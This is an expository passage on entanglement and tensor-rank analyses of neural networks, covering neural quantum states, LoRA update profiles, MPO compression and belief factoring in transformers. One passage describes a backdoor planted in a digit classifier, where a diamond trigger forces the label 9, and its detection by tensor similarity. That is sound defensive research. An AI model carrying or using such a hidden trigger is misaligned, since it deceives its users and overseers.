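A state that just meets the bound may also be too small for good prediction. Suppose the past sets a coin's probability of heads to one of 1,024 equally likely values between 0.45 and 0.55, and affects the future only through a single toss of that coin. The past and the future then share only about 0.002 bits, because one toss reveals almost nothing about the probability. But a model needs 10 bits to store the exact probability.

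The condition also doesn't restrict the form in which a model stores information. As with word embeddings, one can scramble the history state reversibly and undo the scrambling in the rest of the model. A linear probe that reads a topic from one version may still fail on the other. A model that tracks two independent facts could store them in separate subspaces or as a joint distribution over their combinations, and its text would have the same mutual information either way.

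## What do networks that encode real quantum states show?

To apply entanglement to a classifier or a data set, we have to choose an array to treat as a quantum state. A neural quantum state doesn't require this choice, because the network is built to represent a quantum state. It takes a configuration of N spins (two-valued particles, equivalent to qubits) and returns the amplitude of that configuration. Running it on all 2^N configurations would list the complete state, so the entanglement entropy of that list is literally the entanglement of the encoded state.

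Carleo and Troyer introduced the method in 2017. It searches for a ground state by sampling configurations, using them to estimate the energy of the encoded state, and adjusting the weights to lower that energy. Matrix product states serve the same purpose but can represent only limited entanglement, so physicists wanted to know whether neural networks have a similar limit.

### Short connections give an area law

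Carleo and Troyer used a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM). It has one visible unit for each spin and M hidden units, and connections run only between visible and hidden units. Each hidden unit can be +1 or −1, and the amplitude is a sum over all their combinations. Since the hidden units are not connected to each other, the sum becomes a product with one factor per hidden unit:

Ψ(s) = e^(a₁s₁ + … + a_N s_N) × Γ₁(s) × … × Γ_M(s)

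Γⱼ(s) = 2 cosh(bⱼ + Wⱼ₁s₁ + … + Wⱼ_N s_N)

Each s is +1 or −1. The weights and amplitudes can be complex, and the amplitudes still need rescaling so that their squared magnitudes add up to 1.

Deng, Li and Das Sarma (2017), in *Quantum Entanglement in Neural Network States*, gave each hidden unit a position on the lattice and let it connect only to spins within a distance R. Consider the amplitude matrix for a region A and its surroundings B. A factor that involves only spins in A multiplies whole rows of the matrix, and one that involves only spins in B multiplies whole columns, so neither can raise the rank. Only factors with spins on both sides can do so, and their spins all lie within 2R of the boundary. If two configurations of A agree on this strip, their rows are therefore proportional. The rank is at most 2 to the power of the number of spins in the strip, which gives

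S(A) ≤ 2R × (surface area of A) bits

Zhang's argument about image labels also relied on a strip along the boundary, but he had to assume that the task was local. Here the network's connections are local, which anyone can check.

If R = 3 and a line is cut at one point, the limit is 6 bits, regardless of the line's length or the number of hidden units. A matrix product state with a bond dimension of 64 can represent any such state exactly. The theorem holds in any dimension, but it doesn't settle the open question about ground states in two dimensions, because nobody has shown that short-range RBMs can represent all of those ground states.

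*Entanglement Area Law for Shallow and Deep Quantum Neural Network States* (Jia, Wei and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to deep Boltzmann machines with local connections, and to any state whose amplitude is a product of functions that each depend on a few neighbouring spins. Such states can still have long-range order. For example, the ground states of the toric code, a model from quantum error correction, have entanglement spread over the whole lattice, and an RBM with R = 1 represents them exactly.

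### A volume law with few parameters

Long connections remove this limit. Deng and colleagues built an example on a line of N spins with about 3N/2 hidden units, each connected to just two spins. N/2 of these units connect a spin in the left half to the spin in the same position in the right half. With the chosen weights, their factor is

- −2 if both spins are +1,
- 2 if both spins are −1, and
- 0 if the spins differ.

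The amplitude is therefore zero unless the right half of the line is a copy of the left. The other hidden units connect neighbouring spins and contribute factors of √2 or −√2, which affect only the signs. Any block of l consecutive spins, up to half the line, has l bits of entropy, the maximum possible.

For 100 spins, this network has 149 hidden units and 447 non-zero parameters. A matrix product state with the spins in the same order would need a bond dimension of 2^50, or about 10^15.

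The units between neighbours aren't needed for the entropy. Without them, the state consists of 50 separate Bell pairs, each linking spins half the line apart. If we reorder the line so that partners are next to each other, the same state obeys an area law. The volume law therefore comes from the mismatch between the pairs and the order of the spins, much as the pooling order determined which cuts an arithmetic circuit could handle.

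The number of hidden units, M, also limits the entropy. Each setting of the hidden units contributes a product of separate functions of the spins, so the whole state is a sum of at most 2^M product states, and its entropy across any cut is at most M bits. The 50 Bell pairs, with 50 hidden units, reach this limit.

To study typical RBMs, Deng and colleagues drew random weights for networks with up to 22 spins. With one to three hidden units per spin, the average entanglement entropy grew in proportion to the number of spins. It always stayed below Page's value for random states, and it was highest at about 0.7 hidden units per spin. Deng and colleagues attribute the decline beyond that point to the amplitudes becoming more alike. But multiplying many random factors usually makes the products less alike, so a more likely explanation is that a few configurations come to dominate the state.

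High entropy also doesn't make a state typical in other respects. The abstract of a physics talk, *Entanglement features of random neural network quantum states*, reports that some random RBM states have the entanglement profile of a typical state but a different fractal dimension, a measure of how widely the probability spreads over configurations. RBMs can't efficiently represent every entangled state, either. Cesare's *Neural networks take on quantum entanglement* quotes Deng calling them "a very restricted regime", since a universal and efficient representation would let an ordinary computer simulate a quantum one.

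### A limit from the number of nonlinearities

Paul (2025), in *Bound on entanglement in neural quantum states*, found a limit that does not depend on the pattern of connections. It applies to feed-forward networks, in which information never loops back. If such a network has k scalar nonlinearities (neurons, in the simplest case) and acts on n spins, then for any region

S ≤ c · k log n

where c does not depend on n. The proof has four steps:

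1. The first neuron's input is one weighted sum of the spins. Each later neuron can add at most one new weighted sum to what earlier neurons have computed, and so can the output. The amplitude is therefore a function of at most k + 1 weighted sums.
2. If this function is smooth enough, a polynomial of degree d approximates it with an error that shrinks exponentially as d grows.
3. Each weighted sum splits into a part x from region A and a part y from the rest. A power of x + y expands into products of powers of x and powers of y. Counting these products shows that the polynomial's Schmidt rank is at most ((d + 1)(d + 2)/2)^(k+1).
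4. There are 2ⁿ amplitudes, so the error in each must be exponentially small in n. A degree proportional to n achieves this, and the logarithm of the rank then grows like k log n.

A volume law therefore requires k to grow at least as fast as n/log n. The long-range RBMs are consistent with this, since their number of hidden units grows in proportion to n.

Paul's example of logarithmic growth in entanglement entropy is the Dicke state, which gives equal amplitude to every configuration with as many spins up as down. A network can represent this state with one nonlinearity, by adding up all the spins and applying a function that is 1 at zero and 0 at every other integer. The number of spins up in one half fixes the number in the other half, and the halves are correlated only through this count. For 100 spins, the entropy across the middle is about 3.4 bits, and each doubling of the number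 of spins adds half a bit.

"Smooth enough" is an important condition. The function in step 1 must be analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, and it must stay bounded in a surrounding region of the complex plane whose size doesn't shrink as n grows. The weighted sums must also stay within a fixed range. Paul proves a version with weaker conditions, but some condition of this kind is necessary. Suppose we keep the Dicke state's nonlinearity and replace the plain sum with

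(s₁ − s₅₁) + 2(s₂ − s₅₂) + 4(s₃ − s₅₃) + … + 2⁴⁹(s₅₀ − s₁₀₀)

The weighted sum is zero only if the two halves are identical, so the network now encodes 50 Bell pairs. The entropy rises from 3.4 bits to 50, still with one nonlinearity. The sum takes exponentially many values, and no polynomial of moderate degree can equal 1 when the sum is zero and 0 at all its other values.

The theorem doesn't cover ReLU, although Paul's simulations suggest that the same scaling holds. It is also of little use for networks that repeat their computation at every position. Paul tested a transformer that divides the spins into a fixed number of patches, which keeps k fixed. But a language model applies many nonlinearities at every token position, so its k grows in proportion to the text's length, and the bound no longer rules out a volume law.

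### Initial weights and softmax

Autoregressive neural quantum states generate spins one at a time, as language models generate tokens. The network outputs the probability of each spin given the earlier ones, and the product of these probabilities is P(s), the probability of the full spin configuration s. The network also outputs a phase φ(s), and the amplitude of s is √P(s) · e^(iφ(s)).

In *Entanglement and optimization within autoregressive neural quantum states*, Jreissaty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drew the weights of recurrent networks and transformers from a Gaussian distribution and varied its width, σ. They measured the second-order Rényi entropy, a variant of entanglement entropy that is easier to estimate from samples and never exceeds the usual version.

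At σ = 0, all configurations have the same amplitude, which is a product state. As σ increases, the entropy rises to a peak and then falls. For recurrent networks with 20 spins and about 50 memory units, the peak is about half of the maximum of 10 bits. At σ = 50, a sampled network produced the same configuration every time. A single configuration is also a product state, so neither extreme has any entanglement.

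The decline comes from softmax, which turns the network's final scores into probabilities by exponentiating and rescaling them. If two scores differ by 1, softmax gives probabilities of 73% and 27%. If the weights grow so that the scores differ by 10, it gives 99.995% and 0.005%. Jreissaty and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that squares each score and divides by the sum of the squares. Scores of 2 and 1 give 80% and 20%, as do scores of 20 and 10. With this function, the entropy stayed high at large σ, even though the network still generated spins one at a time.

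Transformers behaved similarly. Those with ordinary softmax attention had about a fifth of the peak entropy of transformers with "circulant" attention, whose coefficients depend only on the distance between positions. Jreissaty and colleagues attribute this to the softmax. But circulant attention also removes the queries and keys, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of softmax.

The entropy's growth with system size is harder to interpret. For some values of σ, the entropy of recurrent networks seemed to follow a volume law in chains of up to 32 spins, but grew more slowly in longer chains. For larger σ, the growth stayed nearly linear up to 256 spins. Linear growth can't continue forever, for the same reason that a fixed-size history state limits mutual information. With 40 memory units of 32 bits each, the left half of the chain can influence the right half only through 1,280 bits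 and the latest spin, so the entropy can't exceed 1,281 bits however long the chain is.

### Signal propagation and an entanglement transition

Passetti and Kennes (2023), in *Entanglement transition in deep neural quantum states*, connected entanglement to an earlier result about deep random networks. In the ordered phase, where the weights are small, the activations for two different inputs become more alike with each layer, until the network barely distinguishes them. In the chaotic phase, where the weights are large, even similar inputs lead to increasingly different activations. At the transition between the two, the number of layers over which the network retains information about how similar the inputs were becomes infinite.

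Passetti and Kennes computed the entropy of states encoded by random fully connected networks with 20 layers. Below a weight width of about 1.4, the entropy levelled off as they added spins, which they classify as an area law. Above that width, the entropy followed a volume law, and at about 1.5 it almost reached Page's value. Networks with more layers had a higher peak near the transition.

The result on the ordered side is intuitive because a network that produces nearly the same output for every input gives all configurations similar amplitudes, so the state it encodes is close to a product state. But this area law has a different origin from that of short-range RBMs. The weights are random and every spin connects to every first-layer neuron, so the network treats nearby and distant spins alike. The entropy is bounded regardless of where the spins in the region are.

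The link between the two transitions has also been observed but not proved. The theory of signal propagation assumes infinitely wide layers, while the entropies come from exact calculations on small systems, using networks with complex weights. The networks were untrained, and training could change the entanglement of the states they encode.

### What carries over to ordinary models

Local connections, few hidden units or few smooth nonlinearities limit the separation rank of a classifier, or the rank of a good approximation to it, just as they do for a wavefunction. The same limits apply because they concern how any function depends on two groups of inputs.

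The measured entropies carry over less well to ordinary models, because much of the entanglement can come from signs and phases, which those models don't have. The earlier state with amplitudes ½, ½, ½ and −½ is a small example. If N/2 pairs of spins are each in this state, with one spin of each pair in the left half and the other in the right, the entropy is N/2 bits, yet samples look like independent coin flips. Jia and colleagues describe larger examples called graph states. A language model resembles an autoregressive quantum state with all phases set to zero, and Jreissaty and colleagues found lower entropies for random networks without phases.

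Even a literal entanglement entropy is a property of the encoded state, not of the hidden activations. An RBM with one hidden unit per pair can encode the 50 Bell pairs, up to signs, and so can the network that uses powers of two to pack all 100 spins into a single number.

Conversely, a network can encode a product state while its neurons respond to every spin. For example, we can take any network that encodes a product state and add two identical neurons that each compute tanh of a weighted sum of all the spins. If they enter the output with opposite signs, they cancel, so the entropy remains zero.

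## What does the entropy of weight and attention matrices measure?

Chen and colleagues (not the Chen and colleagues who measured mutual information in text) computed entropies for the matrices inside a language model and called the result "artificial entanglement". They used it to study why one form of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, works about as well as another that needs more computing resources.

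Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a weight matrix. The cheap form, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves the matrix as it is and adds an update

ΔW = (α/r) B A

where B has r columns and A has r rows. Training adjusts only A and B, so the rank of the update is at most r. The number α sets its scale. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 256 adjusts 2.1 million.

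### The profile of an update

The main experiments used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta, and 5,000 examples from Tulu3, a collection of instructions and answers. LoRA, with r = 256 and α = 16, changed only the query and value matrices. Splitting the row (output) and column (input) numbers of a 2048 × 2048 query matrix into binary digits, as described earlier, gives a chain of 22 sites. Chen and colleagues computed the entropy across each of the chain's 21 links and plotted the results as a profile.

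Their baseline is the random matrix mentioned earlier. Its entropy rises by nearly 1 bit per digit from either end, reaching about 10.3 bits in the middle. They call this a volume law, counting each digit as a site.

The updates from both kinds of fine-tuning also follow a volume law near the ends, but their entropy dips around the middle, forming what Chen and colleagues call an "entanglement valley". The valley deepened during LoRA training and became shallower during full fine-tuning, where it almost disappeared in the value matrix but not in the query matrix. Raising α to 256 brought LoRA's entropy profiles closer to those of full fine-tuning. The results were similar for a model with 8 billion parameters and for OpenThoughts3, a data set of reasoning problems.

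### What each cut compares

Only the cut between the row digits and the column digits gives the singular values of ΔW itself. The other cuts compare pieces of the matrix. For example, the cut after the first digit compares the top half with the bottom half, treating each as a list of two million numbers.

The cut after the fifth digit compares 32 blocks of 64 rows. This cut has a natural meaning in this model because the blocks correspond to the layer's 32 attention heads (parallel attention calculations), but its entropy still depends on the order of the rows within each head. Cuts between column digits depend on the arbitrary coordinates of the residual stream.

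Even a simple update can have high entropy at these cuts. A rank-one update, the product of a random column b and a random row a, has zero entropy at the middle cut. But a cut through the row digits splits b, a random list of 2,048 numbers, and a cut between the fifth and sixth of those digits gives about 4.6 bits. The entropy profile therefore has two humps, one for b and one for a, and each starts by rising almost 1 bit per digit.

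Chen and colleagues interpret the volume law as a sign of correlations too complex for a low-rank update to capture. The rank-one example contradicts this, and so do their own LoRA updates, which are low-rank but still show a volume law near the ends. There, a volume law mainly shows that the entries follow no simple pattern in the row and column numbering.

They also checked whether the updates were just noise by comparing their singular values with the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, which describes large random matrices. The updates deviated from it, but a fairer baseline for LoRA would be the product of two random matrices, which also deviates from that distribution at the middle cut.

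### How much of the dip comes from the rank?

At the middle cut, a rank-256 update has at most log₂ 256 = 8 bits of entropy, compared with 11 for an unrestricted matrix. Chen and colleagues prove this limit, and similar counting limits the entropy at neighbouring cuts. If k of the eleven row digits are on the left, the left side has 2^k settings, so the entropy is at most k bits. For each of the 2^(11−k) settings of the remaining row digits, the entries depend on the left side only through 256 numbers. That makes 2^(19−k) numbers in total, so the entropy is also at most 19 − k bits. The smaller of these two limits applies, and the limits on the other side of the middle are symmetric.

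| Digits to the left of the cut | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit for any matrix (bits) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Limit for rank 256 (bits) | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

The rank alone thus turns the peak into a dip of about 1 bit. If B and A are random, the entropy is roughly 8.6 bits beside the dip and 7.8 bits at the bottom. (In the standard version of LoRA, B starts at zero, so the update has no entropy at all until the first training step.)

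The rank limit explains even less for the value matrix. Several heads share their values in this model, so the matrix is only 512 × 2048, and the cut between rows and columns comes after the ninth of 20 digits. For rank 256, the limits after the eighth, ninth and tenth digits are 8, 8 and 9 bits, so the limit doesn't dip at the cut between rows and columns.

The rest of the dip must come from training. Full fine-tuning has no rank limit, so its dip can arise only if some singular values are much larger than others. In Chen and colleagues' plots, the small and intermediate singular values do shrink near the middle cut. The likely cause is the gradient of the weight matrix, which is a sum of terms, one per token, each an error signal times a layer input. If the errors or inputs share a few main directions, the update does too. The other cuts split these terms in ways that have little to do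 with how they arose.

Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the dip reflects a real property of the updates, which is that they act mostly along a limited number of directions. But the singular values of ΔW already show this without the other 20 cuts.

The effect of the LoRA rank r is consistent with this. After one training step, the entropy increased with r. After 1,000 steps, the entropy was hardly higher at large ranks than at moderate ones, and the test loss was hardly better. LoRA therefore seems to leave part of its available rank unused.

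### The "no-hair" claim

Chen and colleagues also computed profiles for attention matrices, including some for texts of 1,024 tokens. The entropy was far below its maximum and hardly changed during training or when they varied α. The same was true of a matrix of inner products between attention outputs at different positions.

They compare this to the no-hair theorem for black holes. According to the theorem, mass, electric charge and angular momentum completely describe a stationary black hole, so an outside observer can't tell what formed it. They propose that attention similarly hides the differences between weight updates, which would explain why LoRA performs as well as full fine-tuning.

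A simpler explanation is that the updates are small. Every run starts from the same trained model, and the attention matrix depends on the original weights plus ΔW. Because the entropy calculation rescales ΔW, the entropy profile doesn't show how large ΔW is. A small enough update will leave attention almost unchanged whatever its profile. Chen and colleagues' stress test is consistent with this. Attention entropy stayed nearly constant for α up to 512, but at α = 4096 it rose suddenly in several heads early in training.

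Equal entropies don't imply the same attention pattern, either. If each of 1,024 positions in a head attends only to itself, the entropy between rows and columns is 10 bits, the maximum. If each position instead attends only to the previous one (and the first to itself), the entropy is 9.998 bits, but the head moves information from each token to the next. To show that two fine-tuned models attend in the same way, one would have to compare their attention matrices or outputs directly.

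Chen and colleagues chose the two learning rates to make the test losses about the same, so the equal performance that the claim is meant to explain is also partly a result of the set-up.

They tested whether the causal mask, which stops tokens from attending to later ones, caused the low entropy. When they recomputed attention without the mask, the entropy rose substantially in some heads and barely changed in others, so the mask partly explains the low entropy, but only in some heads.

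### Why attention entropy can grow logarithmically

Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for attention with random weights and no mask. Suppose a text has T tokens. If every position attends equally to all positions, every entry of the attention matrix is 1/T. This matrix has rank one, and its only non-zero singular value is 1. Random differences between the entries add many small singular values, and their squares sum to a fixed number σ². After rescaling, the small ones have a total weight of

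w = σ²/(1 + σ²)

and the large one has the remaining 1 − w. If the small ones were all equal, the entropy would be

S = −w log₂ w − (1 − w) log₂(1 − w) + w log₂(T − 1)

For w = 0.1 and T = 1,024, the first two terms give 0.47 bits and the last gives 1.00, for a total of 1.47 bits. Each doubling of the text's length adds 0.1 bits. In the actual theorem, the small singular values follow a quarter-circle distribution, which lowers the total by 0.07 bits in this example but doesn't affect the growth. (The constant term that Chen and colleagues print has an extra w log(1 + σ²), which is absent if one adds up the two parts of their proof.)

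They call the result the "Attention Cardy Formula", after the logarithmic law for critical quantum chains. They describe the logarithm as a hallmark of a critical phase, in which a model can maintain dependence between distant tokens.

However, the two logarithms are taken of different quantities. In a critical chain, the entropy grows with the logarithm of the number of sites. In the attention formula, T is the number of rows, which corresponds to the number of configurations of one part. If each binary digit of the row index counts as a site, 1,024 rows correspond to ten sites, and each doubling of T adds one site and w bits of entropy. This is a volume law with a reduced slope, by the convention that Chen and colleagues apply to weights.

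The coefficients also differ in kind, because the central charge of a critical chain depends only on the type of transition, whereas w changes continuously with the size of the weights. If the scores that enter the softmax are independent Gaussian numbers with variance v, then w = 1 − e^(−v), which is 0.1 for v = 0.105 and 0.63 for v = 1.

Chen and colleagues' second formula is further evidence against criticality. In a critical chain, the second-order Rényi entropy also grows logarithmically, but they prove that for random attention it approaches a constant, 2 log₂(1 + σ²) bits, as the text gets longer. With w = 0.1, that constant is 0.30 bits.

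A law that holds for random weights is not evidence that a model has learned anything. Any matrix with one strong mode and weak noise spread over all the others will follow it. A trained model might depart from the law in an informative way, but testing this would require measuring its attention entropy at many text lengths. The published profiles instead keep the matrix size fixed and vary where the matrix is cut.

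The theorem's assumptions also exclude the models in the experiments. Under a causal mask, if each position attends equally to every token it can access, the first position puts weight 1 on itself, the second puts ½ on each of two tokens, and so on. The squared weights sum to 1 + ½ + ⅓ + …, which is about 7.5 for 1,024 tokens and keeps growing with sequence length. The theorem requires this sum to approach the fixed value 1 + σ².

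Chen and colleagues also prove that if a single direction dominates the attention outputs strongly enough, the entropy of those outputs goes to zero as the text gets longer. They note that this condition may fail for random initial weights and that one would have to check it in trained models. If it held, the outputs at all positions would be almost multiples of one vector, so a head could pass on little more than one number per position.

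### Compression as a test

Compression uses the same decompositions, but one can also test whether the model still works after discarding small singular values. Entropy alone doesn't predict how much performance will drop. In the attention example, an entropy of 1.47 bits corresponds to an effective count of about three modes (2^1.47 is 2.8), but keeping only the three largest would discard the other 1,021, which hold almost 10% of the squared weight. How much that affects the model depends on the inputs and on the layers that follow.

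The most common form is the matrix product operator (MPO), a chain of small arrays, each indexed by one part of the row number and one part of the column number. A 216 × 216 matrix, for example, has 46,656 entries. If we write 216 as 6 × 6 × 6, an MPO with bond dimension χ stores 72χ + 36χ² numbers, or 4,320 for χ = 10. At χ = 36, which is enough to represent any matrix of this size exactly, it stores slightly more numbers than the original.

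MPOs and low-rank matrices suit different kinds of structure. The 216 × 216 identity matrix has full rank, but it is a tensor product of three 6 × 6 identities, so an MPO represents it with χ = 1. The product of a random column and a random row has rank one, but an MPO needs χ = 36 to represent it.

Tomut, Jahromi and colleagues (2024), in *CompactifAI*, applied MPOs to the language model LLaMA-2 7B. They first tested which layers could tolerate compression and found that the deeper ones generally could. They then replaced attention and other weight matrices with MPOs, keeping only the largest χ singular values at each step, which reduced the model from 7 billion to 2.1 billion parameters. They briefly retrained the compressed model on general chat data. To make a smaller version, they also quantized the layers they had not converted, storing each number with fewer bits.

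| Version | Memory (GB) | MMLU (knowledge) | HellaSwag (common sense) | BoolQ (reading) | TriviaQA (facts) | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit | 27.1 | 46.4 | 80.6 | 79.8 | 19.0 | 23.1 |
| 4-bit quantization only | 3.4 | 45.5 | 79.3 | 78.2 | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| MPO | 4.1 | 45.3 | 77.9 | 77.9 | 18.3 | 22.6 |
| MPO and quantization | 2.1 | 44.2 | 76.5 | 76.8 | 18.1 | 17.7 |

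With some retraining, the model can lose 70% of its parameters and keep most of its accuracy. But the 4-bit quantized model takes less memory than the MPO model and scores higher on four of the five tests. The smallest version saves another 1.3 GB, but its accuracy in mathematics falls by 5.3 points, more than the 2–3% that Tomut and colleagues give as the overall loss. However, MPOs halved the training time and reduced inference time by 25%, while 4-bit quantization made inference slower.

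Most of the team worked at Multiverse Computing, the company that developed CompactifAI. They didn't compare it with an ordinary low-rank model with the same number of parameters and the same retraining, so their results can't show that the MPO's particular cuts capture something a plain singular value decomposition misses.

*A Practical Tensor-Network Compression Pipeline for Production-Scale Large Language Models* (2026) cites a later evaluation of CompactifAI on Llama 3.1 8B that found large savings in energy and response time. *Compressing Transformer Language Models via Matrix Product Operator Decomposition* (2026) reports that MPOs made each weight matrix of a much smaller character-level model 5 to 13 times smaller, while the model kept over 97% of its prediction accuracy.

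Chen and colleagues also used a chain in fine-tuning, by writing LoRA's matrix A as two smaller arrays. In the earlier example of a 4096 × 4096 matrix, a bond dimension of 32 reduces the trained parameters from 2.1 million to 1.6 million. In experiments with ranks of up to 32, the best test loss was about the same as LoRA's.

According to *When AI meets quantum information* (2026), tensor chains dominate neural-network compression because they balance expressive power against the computation required, and because other tensor networks lack equally mature software. The popularity of chains is therefore not evidence that weights have the structure of a one-dimensional quantum system.

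### Networks that are exactly tensors

In some networks, the whole function from inputs to outputs is a tensor, so its analysis doesn't depend on reshaping a matrix. The basic component is the bilinear layer, which computes two sets of weighted sums of its input x and multiplies them entry by entry:

output = D( (Lx) ⊙ (Rx) )

Here ⊙ is entrywise multiplication, and x includes a constant 1. Each output is a quadratic polynomial, and its coefficients form the array

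Tᵢⱼₖ = Σₕ Dᵢₕ Lₕⱼ Rₕₖ

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) described this form but left open whether such layers would remain competitive in larger models. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, cite later evidence that transformers built this way perform comparably to standard ones. They replace the softmax in attention with a product of two linear attention patterns, so the whole transformer is close to a polynomial. Their method can't handle the other non-linear functions that most leading models use.

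They compare two such networks by the cosine of the angle between their coefficient arrays, which they call tensor similarity. Swapping L and R changes the array but not the function, because both multiply the same input, so they first average each array over the order of its input indices. For a single layer, the main version of the measure equals the average inner product of the two networks' outputs on Gaussian random inputs, suitably rescaled. Computing it requires only the weights, and it equals 1 exactly when one function is a positive multiple of the other.

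To test the method, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a one-layer bilinear network to recognise digits in photographs of house numbers. They then continued training after adding a small black diamond to 10% of the images and labelling those images as 9, whatever digit they showed. The backdoored network answered 9 for 96% of the images with a diamond, and its accuracy on clean test images was 81%. The table shows how clearly each measure separated versions of the network from before and after the attack. Each score is the average similarity within the two groups minus the average similarity between them.

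| What the measure compares | Separation |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Whole coefficient arrays | 0.24 |
| Coefficients for the output "9" only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond separates the versions best, but an inspector would need to know about the diamond. Tensor similarity can be used without that knowledge, but it requires a version of the network from before the attack.

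In another experiment, they stopped showing the network the digit 9 and later reintroduced it. The coefficients for 9 became similar to those from before the network had learned the digit, then changed back. They also applied the method to a two-layer attention-only transformer with 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity revealed several stages of training that other measures did not clearly separate, but they did not identify what changed between stages.

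The full arrays of deep networks are too large to store, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the inner product one layer at a time and average over the order of inputs within each layer separately. A score of 1 still guarantees that the functions are proportional, but proportional functions can score below 1. Suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another does the same with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, but the algorithm gives them a similarity of 0. A low score between deep networks can therefore reflect a different order of multiplication rather than a different function.

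Another drawback of the Gaussian average is that most Gaussian inputs look like noise. Two networks that agree on every real image can therefore have low tensor similarity because they respond differently to noise. However, averaging over these inputs also makes it possible to detect changes that ordinary test images don't reveal.

Tensor similarity also does not measure how a network arranges information between its layers, because a change of coordinates that the next layer undoes does not change the score. Two networks with a similarity of 1 may therefore differ in whether they represent different properties of the input in separate directions.

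## Do trained networks represent independent things separately?

A network that predicts several independent processes can store its beliefs about them in factored form, with one subspace per process, or in joint form, with a number for every combination of their states. Both forms allow the same predictions, so we have to examine the activations to see which one a trained network uses. Shai et al. and Ehrlich et al. did this for small transformers trained on artificial data, for which they could calculate both forms in advance.

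### Predictive vectors

Suppose a source has two hidden states, A and B, and an observer sees only the digits it emits. From A, it always emits a 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B, it either emits a 1 and stays in B or emits a 0 and returns to A, again with equal probability.

After a 0, the source must be in A. The next digit has to be a 1, and after it the source is equally likely to be in A or B. After a 0 followed by n 1s, the probabilities are 1/(n+1) for A and n/(n+1) for B, and the next digit is 0 with probability n/(2(n+1)). The probabilities of A and B form the predictive vector, or belief state.

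A hidden Markov model has a matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ for each token x. The entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that the source, when in state s, emits x and moves to s′. If η is the current predictive vector, written as a row, then seeing x changes it to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾)

The sum is the probability of x, and dividing by it makes the entries add up to 1 again.

### When a product stays a product

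Now run two of these sources side by side and show the observer one of four tokens, one for each pair of digits. Suppose the observer's beliefs about the sources are independent, so the joint predictive vector is η₁ ⊗ η₂. Each token reveals both digits, so its matrix is also a tensor product, T₁ ⊗ T₂. Multiplying the two gives

(η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = (η₁T₁) ⊗ (η₂T₂)

Shai and colleagues prove that if every token's matrix is a tensor product and the predictive vector starts as a product, the vector remains a product after any number of tokens. The belief about each source then updates independently of the others. A network can therefore store the separate beliefs in orthogonal subspaces without losing information, because their tensor product restores the joint vector. In the earlier example of five processes, this reduces the number of dimensions from 242 to 10.

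The parts can be related. In one of Shai and colleagues' examples, the first source's digit determines the second source's transition probabilities. The states of the two sources may be correlated over time, but an observer who has seen the first digit knows which matrix to apply to the second source, so the update is still a tensor product. Shai and colleagues call such parts conditionally independent.

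Ehrlich and colleagues extended the theorem to feedback loops, in which each of two agents responds to the other's latest action. Even if the agents strongly influence each other, an observer can update its belief about each one separately as long as the tokens reveal every action, because the observer then knows what each agent received and did.

### A faulty report links two beliefs

The theorem fails if a token leaves doubt about several parts at once. Suppose two hidden bits come from independent tosses of a fair coin, and a report gives both values. The report is accurate with probability 0.8 and otherwise contains two random bits. The table shows what an observer should believe after the report (1, 1).

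| Hidden bits | Correct belief | Product of the separate beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 1, 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0, 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Each bit alone is 1 with probability 0.9, so a factored representation stores 0.9 for each. If the observer then learns that the first bit was really 0, the report must have been random, and the probability that the second bit is 1 should drop from 0.9 to 0.5, but the factored representation leaves it at 0.9. It has lost the dependence between the bits, which is about 0.09 bits of mutual information.

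This dependence arises because one fault affects both bits. If each bit had its own 20% chance of being replaced by a random one, the correct belief would equal the product in the last column, so the factored form would lose nothing.

Ehrlich and colleagues call beliefs that do not factorise "entangled", but they use the word to mean ordinary statistical dependence. The correct belief in the table is a probabilistic mixture of four definite pairs of bits so, like the two coins that always agree, it is separable by the physicist's definition for mixed states.

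### Five sources behind one stream of tokens

Shai and colleagues tested the theorem with five independent sources. Three were copies of a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 or moves to each of the other two with probability 0.15. It then emits the label of its new state with probability 0.6 and each of the other two labels with probability 0.2. The other two sources were copies of the Bloch Walk, which has four possible outputs and a predictive vector that, like Mess3's, varies in two directions.

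The five outputs can combine in 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 ways. Shai and colleagues made each combination a single token and added a start marker, for a vocabulary of 433. The transformer received only the token numbers, which didn't indicate that each token stood for five separate outputs. It used the GPT-2 architecture, with four layers and a 120-dimensional residual stream. They trained it to predict the next token in sequences of eight tokens.

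Linear probes accurately recovered the predictive vectors of all five sources. They could also do this from a joint representation, so the number of dimensions is more informative. Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to explain 95% of the variance in the activations. This number fell below 10 early in training, then settled at 11. The same measure gives 10 for exact factored vectors and about 135 for exact joint vectors.

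The full joint form requires 135 dimensions, so this network, whose residual stream is 120 wide, could not have used it. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained networks up to 480 wide, and these factored the beliefs too.

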